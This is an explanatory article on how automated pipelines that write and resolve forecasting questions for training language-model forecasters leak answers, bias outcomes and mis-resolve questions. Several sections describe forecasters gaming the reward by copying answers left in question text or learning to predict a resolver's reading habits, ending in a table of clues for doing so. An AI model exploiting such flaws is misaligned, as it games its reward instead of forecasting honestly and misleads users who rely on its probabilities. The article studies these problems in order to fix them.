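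The answers to OpenForesight's questions are names or places, so a forecaster cannot simply lean towards Yes, but the questions can still reveal that something happened. A forecaster whose news stops in mid-June can infer from the question about Ukraine's new prime minister that the country is about to get one. Chandak and colleagues illustrate the value of open-ended forecasting with a question about the company in which the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. For someone forecasting early that year, much of the surprise would have been that the government bought such a stake at all, and the question reveals this. Because the answer has to be one to three words copied from the article, it can hardly ever be "nobody" or "none".

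Late reporting can also leak answers, because earlier news may already have covered the event. When Chandak and colleagues looked up the true dates for their candidate test questions, they kept only the roughly 64% that had resolved within the test period. They did not run this check on the training set because of its cost, so some training questions may come with news passages that already contain the answer.

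### A classifier that reads no news

Paleka and colleagues measured how well a very weak model could predict the answers from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without showing it any articles. They balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time. For questions with four options, they also gave the model the options, and it had to pick the right letter.

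| Questions | Format | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Four options | 25% | Up to 80% | 73% |
| The same pipeline, rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts | Four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | Yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | Yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The classifier's 55% accuracy on Metaculus questions was barely better than a coin flip, but the same accuracy on the rebuilt pipeline's questions was more than twice what chance would give. The newer model in that pipeline was DeepSeek v3, which also wrote OpenForesight's training questions. Better models and prompts therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it.

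The comparison across formats is rough. The writer of a four-option question has to invent three wrong answers, and the real answer may look more natural than the invented ones. Some of the accuracy may also come from general knowledge, since knowing the world as of 2021 is enough to rule out silly options. Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier only catches easy shortcuts. Their view is hard to dispute when the classifier is 80% accurate on events after its training data end, but 55% accuracy leaves more room for general knowledge as the explanation.

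These figures probably understate what a forecaster could find, because the models in training pipelines are far larger than DeBERTa and can pick up subtler patterns.

### Answers left in the question text

The crudest giveaway is a question that contains its own answer. OpenForesight's prompts told the question writer not to reveal the answer, yet over 40% of the questions the selector chose contained the exact answer string. In the Ukrainian example, a line of background naming Svyrydenko as a candidate would have been enough to give the answer away.

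Copying such an answer can earn a much higher reward than forecasting honestly. Chandak and colleagues tested the effect of leaks in a separate set of training runs, and *OpenForecaster*, their blog post about the project, gives the reward in those runs as the Brier-type score alone. A forecaster that states its honest confidence c in its best guess earns c² on average, or 0.09 for a guess with a 30% chance of being right. A forecaster that has learned that the answer is usually in the question can copy a name, state a probability of 1 and earn 1 whenever the name is correct. On a question without a leak, the same habit can earn −1.

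The runs used the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and identical training settings, with three different sets of questions:

- 30,000 questions without any filtering made the model worse at forecasting than it had been before training.
- 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved it.
- 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave higher accuracy and a better Brier-type score than the second set, with a third of the data and training steps.

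*Curating the Future*, the conference version of the paper, reports the first result in its abstract, that training directly on the generated questions lowers performance. Comparing the first two runs is the most informative, because their question sets were the same size and differed mainly in the leaks. The third set also lacked other kinds of faulty question and came entirely from *Forbes*, so leak removal alone does not account for its advantage.

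Chandak and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning is perhaps the explanation, and the way GRPO calculates advantages makes this plausible. Once every attempt at a leaked question copies the answer with full confidence, all the attempts earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. This would slow learning, but for the model to get worse, it must also have carried the copying habit, or something like it, over to clean questions.

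The team could see the damage because it tested all three runs on validation questions from which it had removed the leaks. If those questions had contained the same leaks, the first run would probably have looked like a success.

### Would the pattern hold for questions asked in advance?

Some regularities in a question set are legitimate. Incumbents often win elections, for example, and a forecaster should learn that. When it is unclear whether a pattern is a fault, a useful test is whether it would still hold among questions written before anyone knew the result. An author who doesn't know the outcome cannot let it influence the choice of question, so w₁ equals w₀ and the odds among the questions match the odds in the world.

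The rule "oddly specific, so Yes" fails badly on questions that people ask in advance. Each detail added to such a question makes a Yes less likely, because more things have to come true together. A forecaster that learned the rule from news-derived questions would be overconfident of a Yes, especially on the most detailed questions.

Bosse and colleagues noticed a pattern in FutureSearch's questions that is legitimate for a forecaster to learn. When a large institution had announced a plan and the question asked whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always No. Their examples include EU policy deadlines and the ratification of collective agreements between Canada Post and its union. The pipeline wrote these questions before the results existed. The pattern arises because such institutions are slow, so a forecaster that learns to distrust their timetables makes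 better forecasts.

The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 0.37 and 0.42, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by the amount its average exceeded 0.29 would have improved its Brier score by roughly 0.006 to 0.016. The smaller improvement equals the gap in Brier score between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on these questions.

The test checks whether a question's wording gives away the answer, but not whether the recorded answer is correct. If the resolver records No whenever it fails to find an obscure decision, institutions will appear to act more slowly than they do.

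### Questions that disappear

Even questions written in advance can give away their answers if the pipeline discards some of them after the event. Han and colleagues dropped 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions for lack of an answer, and Turtel and colleagues dropped those they could not settle with high confidence. If a question's chance of being kept depends on its answer, its presence in the dataset is evidence about that answer. The formula above applies again, with w₁ and w₀ now the rates at which questions whose true answers are Yes and No, respectively, are kept.

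In a hypothetical example, a pipeline generates 100 questions, each about whether a different local official will resign by Friday, and 30 of the officials resign. Resignations make the news, so the resolver confirms 27 of them. Reporters rarely write that an official has stayed in office, so the resolver confirms only 35 of the other 70. The pipeline discards the unconfirmed questions. Of the 62 that remain, 27 (44%) resolve Yes, although only 30% of the officials resigned.

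All 62 of those verdicts are correct. But a forecaster with no other information does best in training by predicting 0.44, although the true rate is 0.30. Compared with predicting 0.30, this lowers its expected Brier loss by about 0.018 on the surviving questions and raises it by the same amount on the full hundred. An audit that rechecks the verdicts finds no errors, because the bias comes from the missing questions.

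How much this matters in FutureWorld depends on why its answers were missing. Han and colleagues name publication delays and events that organisers postponed or cancelled. A weather site's delay in publishing is unrelated to whether the temperature in Dallas fell within a particular range, so dropping that question does no harm. But when a question is about whether an event will happen tomorrow, a postponement makes the answer No. A pipeline that drops such questions teaches its forecaster that scheduled events happen on time, the opposite of what Bosse and colleagues found about institutions.

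The share of questions discarded sets only loose limits on the distortion when nothing else is known. Suppose that 30% of FutureWorld's surviving questions resolved Yes. The true share among all its questions could be anywhere from 19%, if every missing answer was No, to 55%, if every one was Yes. Both extremes are very unlikely, but narrowing the range requires information about the missing answers.

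For Foresight Learning, even whether the answers skew toward Yes or No is uncertain. Turtel and colleagues define each training event as one "guaranteed to resolve", but this is true only because unresolved questions are later discarded. Discarding them would remove more No answers than Yes answers, because it is usually easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't. But a resolver that treats a lack of reports as proof that an event didn't happen would keep the No answers, including false ones.

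Discarding questions has its most extreme effect when a set contains only those that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues examined a collection by Halawi and others of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. As with the question about Queen Elizabeth's age, the date gives the answer away, because only a Yes could have been confirmed so early. At least 3.8% of that collection had resolved early in this way. In another collection, by Tao and others, the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions trivial. Both collections draw on prediction platforms, so questions written by people can have this fault too. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the time of the evaluation.

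### What the remedies leave behind

Telling the question writer to hide the answer is not enough, given OpenForesight's 40% leak rate. Rewriting works much better. The selector removed about 90% of the direct leaks by rewriting or rejecting questions, and a search for the exact answer string caught the rest. The two steps together discarded only about 4% of the questions, so the pipeline repaired most of the leaky ones.

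However, a string filter detects only the string itself. It would miss a description of the winner by her current office or home town, and it would miss a question that presupposes the event. FutureWorld makes such hints less likely by leaving its background descriptions out of the forecaster's prompt. This works better for a question about tomorrow's temperature than for one about an unfamiliar lawsuit, where the forecaster may need the background.

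To counter the tilt towards Yes, a pipeline can add similar questions with other outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) had a model write variants of each article-derived question by changing one or two elements, such as the country or the product. Because the original article doesn't cover the variants, a model with web access resolved them. They also forbade the question writer to include anything that would reveal when the question was written.

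The variants can also look odd. One is whether Turkey will report a successful winter crop season for wheat and hazelnuts, and another is the same question about Iran, wheat and pistachios, though neither nut is a winter crop. If variants mostly resolve No, a forecaster can learn to recognise such clumsy combinations and predict No. Some of the same researchers later called the method only a partial fix in their paper on evaluation pitfalls, because the questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

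This pipeline also dropped 2,095 of its 4,763 generated questions (44%) after the check with web access. It dropped a question taken from an article if the web model disagreed with the article's answer, but for a variant it accepted the web model's answer. If the two groups have different rates of Yes, this unequal treatment can again shift the balance of Yes and No answers.

Writing questions only from text that predates the event addresses the cause, because the source text contains no outcome to give away. The guarantee that Ye and colleagues prove for *AlphaBet* assumes that nothing beyond the dated evidence reveals the result. A question drawn from a later article breaks this assumption, even if the pipeline dates its news carefully. The safeguard is strongest when questions are written before the event happens, as in FutureWorld and FutureSearch. In an offline pipeline, the question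 writer's training data may extend past the source text's cutoff. The writer could then favour events reported in that later data, and the source text would show no sign of this.

Writing questions in advance does not prevent the bias that comes from discarding some of them later. To correct it, operators need to keep the discarded questions and settle a random sample of them by hand. In the example of the officials, the sample would show that 90% of Yes questions survive but only 50% of No questions. Dividing the surviving counts by these rates gives 27/0.9 = 30 and 35/0.5 = 70, which restores the original balance. The inverses of the rates can also serve as weights in training. Waiting longer to look up answers also helps, because more questions resolve. FutureWorld waits two days after release for its daily benchmark, though not for its training loop.

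A newer approach trains the question writer together with the forecaster. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, which reads news from 125 websites each day and writes questions about events due the next day. One component identifies weaknesses in the forecaster's past attempts and turns them into guidance for writing harder questions.

This could help against artefacts. If the forecaster predicts Yes on anything oddly specific, a writer that searches for weaknesses should eventually produce specific questions that resolve No. But questions aimed at past failures can also mislead. If a forecaster rightly gives 80% to a certain kind of event and is retrained only on the questions it got wrong, it will see only cases where the event didn't happen and learn to predict against good evidence. EvoForesight avoids this because its writer can choose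 the kind of question but not the next day's outcome. The risk would be greater if the writer had access to the answers and shared the forecaster's reward, since hints in the questions would then raise both models' rewards.

Chen and colleagues turn off the search for weaknesses when they generate test questions, to keep the evaluation unbiased. Their forecaster also ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, an outside benchmark about events in the coming week. Quirks of EvoForesight's question writer are unlikely to explain that result. However, the ranking reflects the whole system, including its search agents and underlying language model, so it shows little about the effect of training the question writer.

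## Ambiguous resolution criteria

A question is ambiguous if two careful resolvers with the same facts and the same text could reach different verdicts. A pipeline can produce such questions even if it hides the answer well and checks its facts carefully.

A question is ambiguous when resolvers can disagree on the answer and another look at the evidence doesn't settle it. This is different from uncertainty about the event. Nobody knows tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but two resolvers will agree on it once the weather station has published it. Ambiguity is also different from a resolver's mistake, which another look at the evidence would correct.

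The clairvoyance test, which the guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, distinguishes ambiguous wording from uncertainty about events. A question passes if a clairvoyant, who knows every future fact, could give it a definite answer. Any doubt the clairvoyant still has must come from the wording. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because someone who knew every trade figure and treaty of the next fifty years would still have to decide what counts as decline.

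### Where the wording leaves room

Vague terms are the most familiar problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of its forecasting tool, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a first paying passenger, and these may happen months apart.

A question's headline sometimes conflicts with its resolution criteria. Polymarket ran contracts on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people, Quartz reported. Polymarket ruled that the raid did not qualify, though many people would call it an invasion. The criteria required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

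Deadlines can be unclear even when the question contains a date. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. "Regularly" might refer to the weeks before the deadline or to any earlier period. The two sides appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the ruling after making it.

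Bets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl were hard to settle because the rapper Cardi B only partly met the criteria. She danced on stage during the halftime show, but it was unclear whether she was singing along, according to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that she had no microphone. Kalshi declared the matter ambiguous and settled at the last traded prices, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's similar contract resolved Yes, and traders disputed that too.

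A question's named source may never publish the information needed to resolve it. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile, which named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source. North Korea launched one, but the department declined to comment, and the exchange resolved the market to No. A clairvoyant could have predicted that resolution, so Gil classes the question as misaligned, meaning that its literal criteria don't match its intent. Such a question would be ambiguous if its criteria left open whether silence means No or annulment.

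One of FutureSearch's questions combines several of these problems. It concerns a civilian aid flotilla bound for Gaza. The answer is Yes if, between 15 October and 31 December 2025, any national government other than Italy or Spain announces that it is sending its navy or coast guard to monitor the flotilla, escort it or help with search and rescue. It is also Yes if a government is "credibly reported as deploying" them for that purpose. Several situations would divide careful resolvers:

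- A minister announces that a frigate will go, and it never leaves port.
- A ship already on patrol nearby changes course to follow the flotilla.
- A navy sent its ship before 15 October, and the ship is still with the flotilla in November.
- One newspaper quotes an unnamed official, and the government denies the report.
- Israel's navy tracks the flotilla in order to stop it. Israel is a government other than Italy or Spain, and tracking is a form of monitoring, so a literal reading gives Yes. The writer almost certainly had protection in mind.

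Bosse and colleagues print only the question's title, and the full criteria may close some of these gaps. But they instruct the resolver agents to "be extremely literal" and to always let the criteria override reasonable interpretations of the question.

### From a reading habit to a reward

Suppose a pipeline asks whether each of many companies will announce a new factory by the end of March, and the question writer uses "announce" to mean a formal statement. In 20% of cases, the company issues one. In another 30%, an executive only mentions the plan in an interview. In the remaining 50%, neither happens.

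A resolver that consistently interprets "announce" broadly records Yes for half the questions. A forecaster that reports 0.2, the correct probability of a formal statement, has an expected Brier loss of 0.34 against these verdicts. Reporting 0.5 instead lowers that loss to 0.25, but raises the expected loss from 0.16 to 0.25 when questions are resolved by the intended meaning. Training therefore pushes the forecaster to raise its probabilities on every question containing "announce", even though it has learned nothing more about factories.

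How much the forecaster gains depends on how consistent the habit is.

| How the resolver reads "announce" | Best report | Average gain over reporting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always strictly | 0.20 | 0 |
| Broadly on a random half of the questions | 0.35 | 0.0225 |
| Broadly for carmakers, strictly for the rest, half the questions each | 0.50 or 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Always broadly | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The two middle rows have the same number of broad readings, but the forecaster gains twice as much when it can predict from the question which reading will apply. It can then adjust its forecast fully where that helps and not at all elsewhere. If the readings are random, it has to settle for a partial adjustment on every question. A resolver that always interprets words the same way is therefore easier to exploit than an erratic one, even though it looks more reliable and its repeated runs will agree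 with each other.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the question's writer meant. If the writer had meant interviews to count, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. If the writer had no meaning in mind, there is no intended outcome to predict, and the forecaster has learned a convention. The harm comes when someone asks the trained model about a factory, means a formal statement, and gets 0.5.

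Gil describes the same choice for human forecasters. When a question's wording differs from what the asker meant, they must either lose points by predicting what was meant or give the asker less information by following the wording. In the North Korean case, traders seem to have bet on the launch itself, so the prices were informative but the traders lost money. If such questions were common, a reward computed from verdicts would train a model not to forecast this way.

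### How common it is

Bosse and colleagues had outside expert forecasters rate 149 of FutureSearch's questions. The experts accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. Since the last group includes other flaws, the experts considered at most 8.1% ambiguous.

Ambiguous wording distorts the reward only if the different readings of a question resolve differently. If no navy goes near the flotilla, every reading resolves to No. This may be why the expert who rechecked 100 of FutureSearch's verdicts found no questions that needed annulling for disputed wording. Three needed annulling for missing data.

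Chandak and colleagues report a much higher figure for OpenForesight. Their selector marked 60% of candidate questions invalid, most often because the article did not unambiguously settle the question with the proposed answer. An article can fail to settle a clear question, so this figure does not measure how many questions were ambiguous. The pipeline also removed these candidates before training, so the figure reflects the share of faulty questions that the question writer produces, not the share that reaches the forecaster.

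Prediction markets offer a much larger sample. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that traders formally disputed 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket contracts, or 0.31%. This average is a poor guide to news-based questions because a large share of Polymarket's contracts are short bets on cryptocurrency prices. The dispute rate was 0.08% for contracts that settle from an automated price feed recorded on a blockchain, 1.01% for contracts that named no identifiable source, and 1.64% for contracts on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a keyword. Disputes are an imperfect measure of ambiguity, since some concern issues other than wording and some ambiguous contracts are never disputed, but the ordering of these rates suggests that ambiguous criteria are a bigger problem for pipelines built on news than for FutureWorld, with its temperature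 readings.

### Traders who bet on the ruling

People already make money by predicting how others will read a rule. In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. More than $160 million depended on the definition, as 404 Media reported in *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

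Polymarket leaves contested results to a vote among holders of UMA, a crypto token. Its market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit first resolved Yes and then, after a dispute, No. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* lists three votes on the question, in which between 92.7% and 93.8% of the voting power went to No. UMA holders had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Knowing about that ruling would have helped a forecaster predict the later votes, but not what Zelensky would wear.

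Quartz reported that the implied chance of an invasion in Polymarket's Venezuelan contracts fell below 5% when Polymarket published its statement that the raid was not an invasion. In the statement, Polymarket told traders how it would read the contract but gave no new facts about the raid.

Models can often predict such rulings too. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models web search and asked them to settle 259 disputed Polymarket contracts, using only information from before the final decision. The best three models agreed with the token holders on 88% to 90% of the contracts, and two of those three gave the same answer in all three attempts on about 96%. These figures overstate how predictable the interpretations are, because some disputes concern facts rather than wording, and material from before a decision can include public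 argument about it. Even so, rulings on contested wording are unlikely to be random.

None of this shows that a trained forecaster has learned to exploit ambiguity. Traders can study one contract for weeks, look up earlier rulings and watch the price. They may also be able to lobby the voters. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous crypto traders discussing and settling some outcomes in an online chatroom. A forecaster in offline training can't talk to the resolver and gets only a reward from it, so it can learn how the resolver tends to read ambiguous criteria only if the same tendency recurs across many questions. The markets show that readings can be predictable and that traders can profit from predicting them. Apparently no one has tested whether forecasters trained with GRPO learn such tendencies in practice.

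Exploitation of ambiguous criteria would be hard to detect from the forecasts alone. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a score for how far a market's price moved before the news broke, as a share of its total move. A score above one can mean either that informed traders acted early or that the price overshot because traders were unsure how the criteria would apply.

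### Stricter templates

The obvious remedy is to write more precise criteria. OpenForesight's criteria include a source, date and answer format. FutureSearch's instructions also require a definition of every relevant term, a start date and a time zone. They suggest replacing vague events with specific indicators. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the writer could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

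Precise criteria help only if everyone uses them. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) notes that Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature uses the weather station in Central Park, whereas Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. A pipeline that gives the forecaster only the headline or a summary of the criteria restores the ambiguity that the fine print removed. According to FutureSearch's guide, paraphrased fine print is the most common bad reason for a forecast to disagree with a market.

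Adding text to resolution criteria does not always improve them. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared disputed contracts with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with any clause on special cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, but among contracts with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with lower odds. The likely explanation is that people add these clauses when they expect trouble, so the presence of a clause marks a riskier contract, while a thorough set reduces the risk. The study was observational, so these correlations may not be causal.

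Strict resolution criteria can be unambiguous and still fail to capture the event a question is about. If a question about war resolves on whether ten missiles are fired, it could resolve yes without a war, or no when a blockade has started one. Gil notes that a trusted arbiter with some discretion can follow the spirit of a question, which tight wording prevents. In training, a precise but poor indicator consistently rewards the forecaster for predicting the wrong thing. The resulting forecasts are acceptable if users see the criteria alongside them, but misleading if users see only the headline question.

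### Checkers that share a blind spot

FutureSearch's ambiguity checker uses a checklist. One item is to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether ten people who looked at the forecasting question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. The flotilla question passed this check. Bosse and colleagues don't give expert ratings for the questions the checker rejected, so it is unclear how much ambiguity it removed.

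Evidence from markets suggests that disputes are hard to predict. Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict which contracts would be disputed, using only the rules and timestamps, on a set where half had been. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% accuracy, but it caught only 34% of the disputed contracts. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, worse than guessing. Mahrous and Di Pietro did better with a statistical model that also used topics and types of source, but reviewing the 5% of contracts it rated riskiest would still have caught only 27% of disputes. Disputes are an imperfect measure of ambiguity, since many arise from conflicting or late reports that no one could foresee from the rules.

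A checker from the same model family as the resolver can miss ambiguities because it interprets the wording the same way. If both read "announce" broadly, the checker will pass a question that uses the word, and the resolver will apply the broad reading every time. A forecaster can gain the most from these missed ambiguities because the resolver's reading is consistent.

OpenForesight uses different model families for writing and checking questions, but Chandak and colleagues do not compare this with a same-family checker. The closest evidence is on resolvers, from Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Kota had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta settle 1,189 Kalshi questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. If two checkers each miss 20% of ambiguous questions independently, both miss 4%. With a correlation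 of 0.6, both miss 13.6%. A second family therefore probably helps, but less than it would if errors were independent. Kota's models all read the same search results, so part of the correlation may come from missing evidence rather than a shared way of reading.

Changing the prompt also helps a little. Of FutureSearch's three Gemini resolvers, the two with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted one on 100 or more. A more direct test, based on the definition of ambiguity, would be to invent several borderline endings for a question, give them to different resolvers before the event, and see whether the verdicts differ. FutureSearch's guide suggests a check that takes less work, reading the forecaster's reasoning. If the reasoning is about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

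### Annulment and soft labels

Annulment can remove a question once its ambiguity has become a problem, but only if the resolver uses it. In the factory example, annulling every case with only an interview leaves 70 questions, 20 of which have a formal statement, so the best report is 0.29. This is still above the intended 0.20 because annulment removes only cases that should have resolved No. However, the forecaster gains less than a tenth of what it would gain from a resolver that always interprets the criteria broadly.

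Dropping doubtful questions before the event avoids this bias. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes in advance all markets on whether someone will mention a given topic, because language models do much worse on them. The prediction market Augur instead lets traders buy a contract that pays out if the question is invalid, as Gil describes. A pipeline could similarly ask for separate probabilities of Yes, No and annulment, so doubts about the wording need not distort the forecast of the event.

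Soft labels keep the question and record the disagreement. If two of three resolvers say Yes, the forecaster is scored against 0.67 instead of 1. Kalshi similarly settled the Cardi B market at 26 and 74 cents, though it took those values from traders' prices. If half of a panel reads "announce" broadly, the interview cases get a label of 0.5 and the forecaster's best report is 0.35. The forecaster still gains by predicting how the panel will read the word, but only as much as it would if the readings were random, and the reward is less noisy. If the whole panel reads the word broadly, the labels are all 0 or 1 and soft labels have no effect.

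Resolver models should vote without debating first. In Kota's experiment, a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right on 83% of questions, but letting the models debate first reduced this to about 76%, because confident models led others to abandon correct answers. When the models were unanimous and highly confident, they were right 97.87% of the time. Training only on those questions would keep 47% of the set, and that subset would probably be unrepresentative.

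Unlike any of these methods, splitting the question makes clear to the user which meaning a forecast refers to. Gil suggests asking for forecasts on several well-specified proxies for whatever the asker cares about. The pipeline would ask separately about a formal statement and about any public mention, and an accurate forecaster would answer 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second. This produces more questions, but their answers are correlated, so a model learns less from them than from the same number of unrelated questions.

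## Predictable errors of automated resolvers

Even when a question clearly defines what counts as Yes, the resolver can record the wrong answer. It may miss the evidence, use a source that the criteria exclude, or treat a current web page as if it described last autumn. A forecaster cannot see these mistakes, but it can often infer from the question which ones are likely.

### FutureSearch's check of its own verdicts

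Bosse and colleagues published probably the most careful check of an automated resolver. Their system resolved 436 of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, the tiebreaker, agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time.

An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors. The system had swapped Yes and No on two questions, once in each direction, and had answered two others that it should have annulled. Using a uniform prior over error rates, the team estimated the error rate at 5/102, or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

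The expert annulled three of the 100 questions in all, and the same method gives an annulment rate of 3.9%, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%. Bosse and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. They may be right, but the interval just includes the Metaculus figure, and many Metaculus questions stay open far longer than three months, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

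The annulment figures are less favorable to the resolver. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, and even the low end of the interval implies 16. The system annulled five, so it probably resolved most of the questions without a fair answer as Yes or No.

### Error rates elsewhere

Automated resolvers can also be tested on prediction markets, which have official results to compare with. Chainlink, a group that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested GPT-4o with web search on 1,660 Polymarket questions, each with more than $100,000 in trades. The model was right on 89.3% of them (*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), people who propose answers to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's contracts, are right 98.2% of the time. UMA also runs an experimental bot that proposes answers alongside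 them.

| Resolver | Questions | Matched the reference answer | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agents | 100 of its generated questions | 96% | A human expert |
| GPT-4o, tested by Chainlink | 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket questions | 89.3% | Polymarket's results |
| Three models voting, tested by Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 82.9% | Kalshi's results |
| DeepSeek V3.1, tested by Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket contracts | 89.6% | UMA's final rulings |
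| UMA's bot | Polymarket questions on sports and asset prices | 99.3% | Polymarket's results |

These figures reflect the choice of questions as much as the quality of the resolvers. FutureSearch had already removed questions that its verifiers considered hard to resolve, and Chainlink chose markets with plenty of news coverage. Kota gave the models at most ten search results per question and required a Yes or No answer. Newer models outperform all of those in the table, so current error rates are probably lower.

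None of these resolvers supplied rewards for training. Turtel and colleagues and Han and colleagues, whose resolvers did, report no error rate for them.

### Why the pattern matters more than the average

In Chainlink's results, accuracy varied widely by subject. GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions, but on only 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of politics questions. It struggled with the order of events and with counting, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News stories seldom contain such counts. In Kota's experiment, the best voting method was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 58.0% of the 50 questions about companies.

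A forecaster can tell a question's subject from its text. The formula for the best report implies that the forecaster can then treat the resolver's verdicts on football matches as correct, and adjust its forecasts about companies if the resolver's errors on company questions tend to favor one answer.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) examines how label errors affect a small model trained on a larger model's labels, though for ordinary classification rather than forecasting. Based on experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, it estimates that random errors in 3.5% of the labels lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, and that swapping easily confused answers in the same share of labels lowers it by about 1.3 points.

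FutureSearch's check was too small to reveal a pattern. It found two wrong Yes/No verdicts, in opposite directions, which is equally consistent with an unbiased resolver and with one that leans towards No on obscure regulations and towards Yes on announced plans. An auditor would have to check a few dozen questions of each kind to tell the two apart.

### The habits behind the errors

Bosse and colleagues also inspected individual questions and describe several habits that recur.

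The most important error is treating a lack of search results as proof that nothing happened. This is sometimes reasonable, since everyone would have heard, for example, if the United States had attacked Greenland. But one FutureSearch question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders between mid-October and the end of 2025. Settling it requires searching OFAC's database, and web agents are bad at filling in forms. The Gemini agents relied on Google results instead and got it wrong. Another question was whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of Blue-Raman, an undersea cable. It was hard because no newspaper would report that neither had done so.

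Gemini 3 Pro also tends to accept search result snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. The prompt told the agents to try extremely hard to find the named source and not to stop at a snippet, but Bosse and colleagues found that the model follows such instructions poorly.

Resolvers can also rely too much on a web page's "last updated" date. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page and resolved the question based on a "last updated" date within that period. This method works only if the date covers the list of awards and changes whenever the list does. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback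 Machine, an archive of old web pages.

Finally, the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled no questions, since all five annulments came from Opus 4.5. The prompt may have contributed, because it asks for a Yes or a No and mentions annulment without listing it as a possible answer. Of the three questions that the expert annulled, one depended on data that officials could not collect during a US government shutdown. For the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the necessary figures.

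The table lists what a forecaster could learn from each habit. Bosse and colleagues describe the habits, but the clues and the direction of the shift are inferences.

| Resolver's habit | Clue in the question | Where the best report moves |
|---|---|---|
| Treats no search results as a No | A minor agency, a searchable register, or an event that few outlets would cover | Down, towards the chance that the event happens and also shows up in a search |
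| Accepts snippets from excluded sources | A strict official source for something the press reports earlier or more loosely | Towards what the headlines will suggest, which is often up for an announced plan |
| Reads a current page as evidence about a past period | A list or total that keeps changing after the deadline | Towards what the page will show when the resolver looks, which is up if the list only grows |
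| Never annuls | A statistic that the source might delay, cancel or never publish | Towards the resolver's usual answer when it finds no figure |

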